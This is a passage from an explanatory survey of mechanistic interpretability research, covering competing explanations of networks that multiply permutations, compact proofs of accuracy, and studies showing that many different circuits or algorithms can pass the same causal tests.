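- Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, also meet it and reward both accuracy and simplicity. Nobody yet knows how to make them informative for much larger models.

The usefulness of these ratings depends on the virtues they measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only reliable signs of truth as virtues, but they don't show that the features on their list qualify. They refer to a 2018 book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler and say they hope the reader will agree. Accuracy is easy to justify as a sign of truth, since it is the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. Simplicity is harder to justify, because training rewards a network for good answers whether or not the mechanism that produces them is simple.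 Wang's circuit was simpler than the version with 63 more components, but it was a worse guide to the network's errors.

Researchers could test whether simplicity is a sign that an explanation is correct, because they can build networks whose algorithms they already know. Sun and Toneva, for example, made 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10, using six known algorithms. A study of such networks could record how often the simpler of two explanations is correct. Lange thinks this kind of track record can give an explanatory virtue evidential value in a particular field.

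### Whether there is one right description

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has a single correct description. Researchers often speak of finding a network's "true" features, and are troubled when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several and nothing seems to determine which list is correct. Williams and colleagues reply that the life sciences have no single correct level of description either. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and a single activity at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at a lower level.

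On their view, the best way to divide up a network depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to control its outputs may need a different description from someone who wants to detect deception. This is a good reply to anyone who demands one true list of features, since a coarse list and a fine one can both be accurate. But some disagreements don't depend on purpose. Suppose one researcher says that a network adds x and y first, and another says that it adds y and z first. They can take the intermediate sum from a run on 2, 4 and 8 and put it into a run where x is 1 and z is 3. The first researcher should expect an output of 9 and the second an output of 13, so at least one of them is wrong.

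Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that evidence can count against. For example, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds to faces should check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it. Like Williams and colleagues, they think the right level depends partly on what needs explaining, but they also look for what stays the same when conditions change. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders separately, individual features often differ, while the larger sets of directions they occupy are more stable, which is a reason to trust the larger sets more.

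Hu and colleagues also separate several claims that researchers often conflate. The weakest is that a network contains certain information. Researchers often establish this with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the activations. But a probe may find information that the network never uses. For example, Llama did not use the circle of months in its activations for addition.

Researchers have to change the information and see whether later calculations change as expected to show that the network uses it. Even then, they may learn only that a part is causally relevant, not what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region stops a finch from singing properly, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary effect came partly from disruption to other regions, so it didn't reliably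 show what the silenced region does. Removing an attention head from a network can be misleading in a similar way, because later parts sometimes compensate for the missing head.

To identify the causal role of one part of a network, researchers need an intervention for which rival accounts of that part predict different results. They can use a well-chosen interchange intervention for this, but faithfulness scores alone aren't enough.

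Testing only one part of a system may not show how its parts work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could therefore keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which the researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side. The addition network needs more than one experiment for the same reason. Swapping the sum of x and y tests what one place holds, but Geiger and colleagues also require a test of the place that holds z before they accept that the network combines the two as the algorithm does.

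## Two rival explanations of networks that multiply permutations

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained small networks to multiply permutations and reported that the networks had learned different algorithms. Both algorithms give the right answers, and each team had looked inside its networks and run experiments that seemed to confirm its account. A third team then found structure that both teams had missed, and compared explanations by whether they could help prove that the networks were accurate.

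### Permutations, cosets and matrices

Three objects in a row, in places 1, 2 and 3, can be rearranged in six ways, including the one that leaves everything where it is. Mathematicians call these rearrangements permutations. They call doing one after another multiplying them, because the result is always a single permutation. The order matters. If we swap the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3, the object that began in place 1 ends in place 3. If we do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends in place 2.

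The six permutations form a group. This means that multiplying any two members gives a member of the group, one member changes nothing, every member has an inverse in the group that undoes it, and when we multiply three in a row, it doesn't matter which neighboring pair we multiply first. The hours on a clock face also form a group under addition.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. For example, only two of the six permutations leave the object in place 3 alone, the one that does nothing and the one that swaps places 1 and 2, and these two form a subgroup. This subgroup divides the six permutations into three blocks of two, called cosets, according to where they send the object in place 3. It also divides them in a second way, according to which object they bring to place 3.

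A representation assigns each permutation a square table of numbers, called a matrix, so that the product of two permutations is assigned the product of their matrices. If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2×2 matrix describes it. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 otherwise.

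Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. The networks in this dispute take in two permutations, pass them through one layer of neurons, usually 128, and score each of the 120 possible products. The product with the highest score is the network's answer.

### Matrix multiplication or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks work with matrices:

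1. The first weights turn each of the two permutations into its matrix.
2. The neurons multiply the two matrices.
3. For each possible answer, the last weights multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is the answer's score.

The right answer undoes the product, leaving the identity matrix. No other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. With the triangle, the right answer scores 2 and each wrong one scores 0 or −1.

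In their main network for five objects, the traces from two representations, the sign and one with 4×4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The weights that read the inputs consisted almost entirely of the same two representations. Seven neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the 4×4 matrices and two never fired. Only 11.3% of the variation in the 119 neurons corresponded to the product of the matrices, and most of the rest corresponded to the two inputs separately. But the network did worse than random guessing when the team removed the part corresponding to the product, while removing the other parts made no difference.

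In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied this setup and reached a different conclusion. On their account, a typical neuron tests whether the two permutations together move an object from one particular place to another, such as from place 1 to place 3. The first permutation moves the object in place 1 to some place, and the second moves an object from some place to place 3. If these two places are the same, the permutations together move the object from place 1 to place 3.

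A neuron can test this by subtraction. Suppose its weights give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. The neuron subtracts the value of the place the first permutation delivers to from the value of the place the second collects from, so the result is zero only if the places match. The result depends only on the coset that each permutation belongs to. These neurons replace negative numbers with zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the negative differences. When either neuron fires, the journey has not happened, and the network raises the scores of answers that don't include it. Five objects have 25 possible journeys, which together identify every permutation.

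Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks to multiply permutations of five objects and 100 to multiply permutations of six. In the vast majority of neurons, each input's contribution was almost constant within each coset of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects, and the other two still scored at least 98%.

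The scores alone don't show which account is right. Take any two permutations of three objects, count the objects that both send to the same place, and subtract 1. The result is 2 if the permutations are identical and 0 or −1 if they aren't, just like the traces. A network that counts these matches will therefore produce scores that look like traces, even if it never multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this link. They also looked for the matrices inside their networks and found no evidence of them, except for the sign representation.

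Stander and colleagues then tested their own account. If the neurons depend on two values canceling, reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the network's accuracy, while reversing both should do no harm. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed one and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They also replaced each neuron's activation function with the absolute value, which should improve the test for a zero difference, and the networks became more confident in the right answers. They thought the matrix account would not have predicted this.

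In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the whole group and {0}, so the networks can't be using cosets. Every intervention still had the same kind of effect as before. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it, because networks with a different mechanism produce the same kind of results.

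### The structure both teams missed

In the triangle example, each of the six matrices permutes the three arrows that run from the center to the corners. Wu and colleagues found sets of arrows like this in the weights of their networks. For five objects, the simplest set is five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

In Wu and colleagues' account, a neuron's value for each place is how far the corresponding arrow reaches along a line through the center of the triangle. If the triangle has the right size and tilt, the values are 2, 0 and −2. The matrices move the arrows, and the contributions are constant within cosets because all the permutations in a coset move a given arrow to the same place. The first two teams had therefore each described part of the same neuron. Wu and colleagues proved that, for one neuron's response to one input, their pattern is equivalent to the two earlier patterns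 combined.

They added an account of how the neurons work together. In networks that fit their account, all the neurons that share a set of arrows also use the same line, and there is at least one neuron for every pair of arrows. The pair also determines which answers the neuron favors. In the triangle example, suppose each neuron lowers the score of every answer that includes its journey by the neuron's activity, and raises every other answer's score by half that amount. For any two input permutations, the nine neurons together then give the right answer a score of 4, two wrong answers 1 and three wrong answers −2.

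The account also explains why networks use some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks to multiply permutations of five objects and found that they used one 4×4 representation much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues found that the more popular one needs a set of 5 arrows, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set gives the order of popularity that Chughtai's team had observed. This is good evidence for the account, since nobody had designed it to fit those frequencies.

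The fuller account only partly reconciles the two explanations. Both earlier patterns appeared in all 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained on permutations of five objects, but the fuller account fitted only 55 of them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Nearly all of these networks multiply permutations perfectly, so we can't use accuracy to tell which explanation is best. Wu and colleagues instead used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation.

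Gross and colleagues first tried this on 151 networks that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it.

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| A small part of the explanation | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| The whole explanation | 70.2% at best | about 2 million |

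For permutations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes in a network's weights and a label for each neuron, which states its representation and its arrows. The program then does the following:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's lead, meaning how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's. The lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
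3. For each pair of permutations, it calculates the most that the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce the lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right.

In the triangle example, the lead is 4 − 1 = 3. If the differences can reduce it by at most 2, the real network's answer is certainly right. If they could reduce it by 5, the program guarantees nothing, even if the answer is right. A false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is too high, because the program measures the difference from the real network in step 3.

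Researchers judge the explanation by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy and by how much faster the program is than checking every input. On networks that multiply permutations of five objects, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half.

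Wu and colleagues found two kinds of failure. In some networks, neurons that should have shared a line used different lines. These networks tended to have larger weights and to be less confident in the right answers, so training may have reached a poor solution. In others, the neurons for some pairs of arrows were missing. One or both problems affected 45 of the 100 networks, and the average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

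The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. It implies that certain values cancel, but it doesn't specify those values or exactly how much each neuron should change each score. The program had to assume the worst about both, and the possible errors were larger than the lead. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it doesn't describe how the neurons multiply the matrices.

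The speed comparison makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, because it leaves out the time spent finding the label for each neuron. Wu and colleagues repeated that step several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. Their account also fits other groups less well. Among networks trained on the group of 60 permutations of five objects that take an even number of swaps, 78% had one of the two problems.

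### Truth or compression

The guarantee is about a network's answers, which all three teams already agreed were right. It is evidence about the mechanism only because the program compares the real weights with the idealized ones in step 3. If a network reached the right answers in a very different way, its weights would be far from the idealized ones and the guarantee would collapse. Similarly, nobody could use the wheel account to shorten a proof about a sealed box that contains a lookup table. The rule that the network multiplies permutations correctly cannot shorten a proof on its own, because it gives the program no way to avoid checking every input.

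Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue in their virtues framework that an explanation generally has to describe a causal mechanism to yield a useful guarantee. Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs, so the framework is not fully independent of them, but the permutation results support the claim.

A fast proof with a tight guarantee is therefore strong evidence that an explanation describes the network's weights. But two explanations that lead to the same idealized network will get the same guarantee, so we can't use the method to decide whether to describe a neuron in terms of cosets or of matrices and arrows. For a single neuron that may not be a real disagreement, since the descriptions are mathematically equivalent.

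A short proof is not by itself evidence that an explanation is true. The shortest possible proof shows only that accuracy can't be below zero, which explains nothing because it holds for every network. Gross and colleagues also found that their shorter proofs tended to depend on simplifications that were less faithful to the network, such as ignoring small but real patterns in the weights. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fit the simplification more closely. The tightness of the guarantee is therefore the main evidence that an explanation is true, while the proof's length measures how much the explanation compresses. Researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

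A poor guarantee is also weak evidence that an explanation is false. The coset account correctly describes a pattern in every network that Wu and colleagues examined, yet it scored zero, as a completely false account would have. They admit that their program may have given it a weaker guarantee than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a program requires judgment. They therefore see proofs and interventions as complementary, since a good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against one.

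The method may have been most useful on the networks for which it failed to produce guarantees. These networks were as accurate as the others and showed both of the earlier patterns, so a researcher who relied on those tests would have thought that the same explanation covered them all. The missing guarantees led Wu and colleagues to examine them again.

### The same dispute over modular addition

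Modular addition is also a group operation, and Chughtai and colleagues presented their algorithm as a generalization of one that Neel Nanda and others had found in networks trained on modular addition. In that earlier algorithm, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying two of them adds their angles. Zhong and colleagues later contrasted this "clock" method with the "pizza" method.

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods carry out one abstract algorithm, which they connect to cosets. With a prime number of hours, such as 59, there are no useful subgroups, but they found that neurons respond to approximate cosets. These are sets of numbers that lie close together once we rearrange the circle by counting around it in steps of a fixed size. Each neuron narrows down the answer only roughly, but combining neurons with a few different step sizes is enough to identify it. Exact remainders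 can be combined in a similar way. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They argue that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Across hundreds of networks, they examined the combined input to all the neurons that share a step size. These inputs formed nearly the same flat disc in the designs that were supposed to produce clocks as in those that were supposed to produce pizzas, and a flat disc is the shape expected from the pizza method. Two of Zhong's own networks, one of each type, also matched. Neurons in both designs responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong's team had treated as the mark of a pizza.

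This is strong evidence that the two designs work more similarly than Zhong and colleagues thought. The proof that the clock can't arise assumes, for instance, that each neuron's response to each number follows a simple wave, and the networks came close to meeting the proof's assumptions. Whether all networks for modular addition use the same algorithm depends more on how much detail we count. In another design, which passes the two numbers to the neurons separately, the inputs formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because flattening the doughnut in a certain way gives the disc.

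In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, under simplified conditions, training almost always leads each neuron to use a single representation and reduces its weights to a few arrows that fit together in a particular way, much as Wu and colleagues had observed. This makes that part of Wu and colleagues' account more credible, because the evidence no longer comes only from inspecting finished networks. But the proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every possible pair. For groups in which order matters, it covers only individual neurons, whereas Wu and colleagues' main contribution was to describe how neurons work together.

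According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still can't tell which representations a network will use until they have trained it, and networks that do equally well on the training data can learn different algorithms and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

### Proofs about larger networks

A program that saves a second and a half on a two-second task has no practical value, so the method matters only if it works on networks with too many possible inputs to check. According to Gross and colleagues, the main obstacle is that no explanation accounts for every number in a network, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained remainders combine in the worst possible way. When they treated the remainder in each of several sets of weights separately, the possible error in their networks was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Such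 errors can multiply further in networks with more layers. They suggest estimating how the remainders typically combine, but this would no longer give a strict guarantee.

Researchers also had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe the activations in many layers with a single list of features. A proof could follow each feature through the network separately if features didn't interact. But in a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the combined strength of the features acting on it. The method gave useful limits on the error within some layers but no useful guarantee for the whole model.

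Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions made its features easier to use in a proof but less accurate as a description of the model. The strongest feature's share rose to 80%, while the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations grew by about 20%. In the model's second layer, a crosscoder trained with the same setting preserved only about half as much of the model's performance as before.

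## When several mechanisms pass the same tests

The coset and matrix explanations of the permutation networks each passed the tests chosen by the researchers who proposed them. In a small enough network, researchers can count every explanation that passes a given set of tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable, meaning that only one passes. They found more than one passing explanation in almost every network that had any.

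### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Both algorithms give the right output for all four pairs of inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses.

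The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations with two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that gives the right outputs without the rest of the network, then works out which logical operation each of its neurons performs. In "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. These neurons pass if every interchange intervention on them gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

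Two explanations are incompatible, on Méloux and colleagues' definition, if they address the same behavior and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This excludes harmless cases in which one explanation only fills in details that another leaves out. None of the four questions they asked about the XOR network had a single answer:

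| Question | What passed |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network computes XOR? | 85 circuits, each of which gets every answer right without the rest |
| What do the neurons in a given circuit do? | About 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where does the network carry out a given algorithm? | Several places for each algorithm, 159 in all |

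A network with six hidden neurons had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

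A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "or". With a cut-off of 1.5, the same neuron computes "and". Some of the conflict between interpretations may therefore come from forcing a yes-or-no description on a neuron that computes a sum.

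The 85 circuits also conflict less than they seem to. Each can compute XOR by itself without ruling out the others, just as a sealed box can contain both a wheel and a lookup table. They conflict only if each is supposed to be the only way the intact network gets its answers, and running a circuit without the rest of the network doesn't test that.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control what the network does. Their example is a dispute over a popular method for finding where a network stores a piece of information. Critics objected that the method can activate pathways that are dormant when the network runs normally, and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that its explanations still help people predict and control the network.

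This is a good answer for someone who wants to change a particular output and has checked that the change works. It helps less with inputs that nobody has tried. XOR has only four pairs of inputs, so explanations that agree on all four can predict different outputs only if someone interferes with the network. A language model constantly receives new inputs, and two explanations that have agreed so far may predict different answers to the next one.

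### When any translation is allowed

The what-then-where strategy has another problem. To say that some neurons hold an intermediate result, researchers need a translation between activations and results. They usually allow only linear translations, in which the result corresponds to certain directions in the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it if the translations aren't restricted. The main conditions are that every layer still distinguishes all the inputs, and that at every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.

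Suppose, for example, that the sealed box really contains a lookup table. A defender of the wheel account can define "the position of the wheel" as the answer in the entry that the box is about to read. With the dials at 8 and 6, this supposed wheel is at 2. To turn it one position forward, the defender makes the box read the entry for 8 and 7, and the display shows 3, as the wheel account predicts. Every test of this kind will succeed, because the defender does the arithmetic when choosing which entry the box reads.

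Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They gave language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters the same kind of task Wang's group used, choosing between two names to complete a sentence. With a flexible enough translation, an algorithm for this task passed 100% of the interchange tests even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear translations did much worse on the untrained models and came close to 100% only when the model had learned the task.

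That seems a good reason to insist on linear translations, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify the restriction formally. The restriction would also be a mistake if networks store some information non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that holds a causally relevant quantity in a non-linear form, but it cites small networks that learned to do so when trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger than this suggests. A linear translation is thus a reasonable default, but a researcher who relies on one is testing the algorithm together with an assumption about how the network stores information.

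Testing on new data can expose some bad translations. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another set. A translation that only memorizes which activations go with which answers can't be expected to work for names that weren't in its training data.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can find one and then look for another. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2 and the same task of choosing between two names. Their second search penalized reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time when all connections outside it were set to zero. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared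 in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible circuits. Each connection adds a little to the scores of the possible answers, and there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose even 10 connections out of 100. With so many combinations, many that share few connections will produce nearly the same scores. The scores don't have to match exactly, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one.

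However, the 11 connections that all the circuits shared got more than 90% of the answers right by themselves. The circuits were therefore more alike in the connections that produced most of the right answers than in their full lists of connections. Chen and colleagues narrowed the shared part down to three connections, which still scored 86.7%, and argue that none of the three is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. They also found good circuits without any of the three, but only by running a separate search for each of the two orders in which the names could appear. These results are strong evidence against a unique circuit but weaker evidence against a common core.

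The number of alternatives also depends on how much a circuit has to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues first required circuits only to pick the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their connections. When circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34%.

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to recognize a repeated sequence of words and copy the word that had followed it before. Circuits extracted using rare words had somewhat different connections from those extracted using common words. But connections that appeared for only one group of words helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their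 own. Swapping activations between rare and common words also left the result unchanged. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of many equivalent circuits.

Finding no differences is informative only if the tests can detect them. The researchers therefore trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and checked that the rules used different parts of the network. The same tests detected this difference.

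Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that circuits are often not interchangeable. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small chooses between the names. The analysts might reasonably differ in how they rank connections, what they substitute for the activity they remove, how they measure success and so on. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of such choices, all with precedents in published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

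The two statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common statement attributed the behavior mainly to the network's early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

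Mahale also used Cohen's kappa to check whether the circuits got the same sentences right. Kappa is 1 if two circuits always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. The result was 0.015. Mahale takes this as an answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, since equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

The two studies disagree partly because they compared different things. The Pythia researchers changed the words and kept the search method fixed, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changed the method itself. A third of the resulting circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right only about half the time, so it isn't surprising that they had little in common. But poor accuracy can't fully explain the disagreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even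 for sizes with 95% accuracy. At that level the disagreement is about a few mistakes, and circuits often fail to reproduce the network's mistakes anyway.

The comparisons also use different standards. Two circuits that each fail on a different tenth of the sentences have the same average accuracy, so they can look interchangeable in a transfer test but unrelated when compared sentence by sentence. One study is about copying and the other about choosing names, so both could be correct for their own task. Neither study justifies treating a list of connections as evidence of a particular mechanism without further tests.

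### Alternatives when a model is unsure

Whether a group of neurons has a substitute can also depend on how confident the model is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run that asked only for the main character, and the models usually answered "Simba" instead. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

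Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer by only a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger.

Simple arithmetic may account for much of this. Suppose each neuron reduces Scar's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons will overturn it, and 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must overlap. The neurons' effects in Yavuz's data did roughly add up this way. Even when the lead is large, there could still be substitutes among the thousands of neurons outside the chosen 12. Yavuz also chose the cutoff between small and large preferences after seeing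 some of the results, and describes the finding as exploratory.

In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from a question about a different city changed almost nothing. The preference depended partly on these neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the city.

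### What a finite experiment can establish

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, set out a general theory of which claims about mechanisms experiments can settle, and at what cost. It starts from the true mechanism and all the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Of these, the one that is hardest to tell apart from the truth determines the cost. He and colleagues measure how far away it is by the information distance, D*:

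D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

θ′ stands for a mechanism that would make the claim false, a for one of the available experiments, and wₐ for the share of trials spent on it. Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under the true mechanism and under θ′. KL is the average natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio Pₐ/P′ₐ when outcomes come from the true mechanism. D* is the average evidence per trial against the closest false alternative when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way.

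Suppose the experimenter accepts a probability of at most α of asserting the claim when it is false. Any procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually if it is true then needs, on average, at least this many trials:

log(1/α) / D*

If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.1, the minimum is about 30. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough.

Turning the dials of the sealed box can't show that it contains a wheel, because a table would produce the same answers at every setting. Each trial has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so D* is 0. Pushing in a rod can help distinguish the two. If a table is the only alternative, and the rod stops a wheel with a probability of 0.95 and a table with a probability of 0.05, D* is about 2.65 and the minimum number of trials is just over one. With a less reliable rod that stops a wheel 60% of the time and a table 40%, D* falls to about 0.08 and the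 minimum rises to about 37.

He and colleagues built two networks that give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, at the moment the experimenter reads them. In one, four units feed back into each other, while in the other, signals travel along a chain in one direction. The networks differ in "integrated information", a measure of how far a system acts as a whole, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. The feedback network has 0.28 bits of it and the chain has 0. Trials that read only the outputs can't tell the networks apart, however many are run, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

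Trained networks can also behave identically but work differently inside. He et al. examined 30 networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, all with perfect accuracy. In each network, they looked for the smallest group of units that carries this information. A group qualified if copying its activations from another run made the network give that run's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

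In language models, He and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carried the choice between the two names at the last word, while leaving the rest of the network running. In GPT-2 small, the smallest group that worked had three heads, and it was the only group of three that worked among the 14 most influential heads. Five models with the same design but different random starting weights needed two heads each, and in each of them only one of 10,296 pairs was enough. These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who asked which connections could do the whole task alone.

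They then tested claims about seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was that some group of heads, no larger than a given size, was enough to carry the answer at a stated success rate. Before the tests, they recorded the claims and predicted how many interventions each would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

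This high success rate is compatible with the thousands of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because these claims are modest. To show that some group of three heads is enough, an experimenter needs to find only one such group, however many others there are. Showing that no smaller group is enough takes far more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller group. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

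The number of interventions needed also rises steeply as the true success rate gets close to the required one. If the claim requires 90%, showing it for a group that succeeds 91% of the time takes about four times as many interventions as for one that succeeds 92% of the time. Near the required rate, researchers who simply measure success on a sample and report the result can easily accept a false claim. With samples of 100 sentences, this practice led to that error 38% of the time when the true rate was half a percentage point too low.

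### What a claim has to specify

"This circuit performs the task" could mean that the circuit can do the task alone, that the network relies on it, or that nothing else in the network could do the same. The first can be true of many circuits at once. Evidence for it is often easy to get but does little to support the other two. Researchers therefore have to say which they mean before they can tell what would make the claim false, and they need to know that to calculate D*.

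They also have to say what counts as the same mechanism. Sun and Toneva offer a way to compare two networks without first explaining either. They make variants of the first network by altering parts that don't affect its behavior, which keeps the mechanism the same. They then check whether the second network's activations resemble the first's about as closely as the variants' activations do. A score of 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two networks. Among networks with known algorithms, those that sort a list in four different ways before checking it scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against networks that count instead. Whether two networks that sort differently have the same mechanism depends on whether the claim is about sorting in general or a particular way of sorting.

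The claim about GPT-2 small is specific enough to test. It concerns pairs of sentences that differ only in which name appears twice. If a researcher copies the output of three specific heads at the last word from one sentence to the other, the model gives the other sentence's answer a higher probability than the original answer more than 90% of the time. Copying the output of any one or two heads doesn't have this effect. These results don't explain how the earlier layers detect which name appears twice. Explaining that would require comparing competing explanations and testing them with separate interventions.

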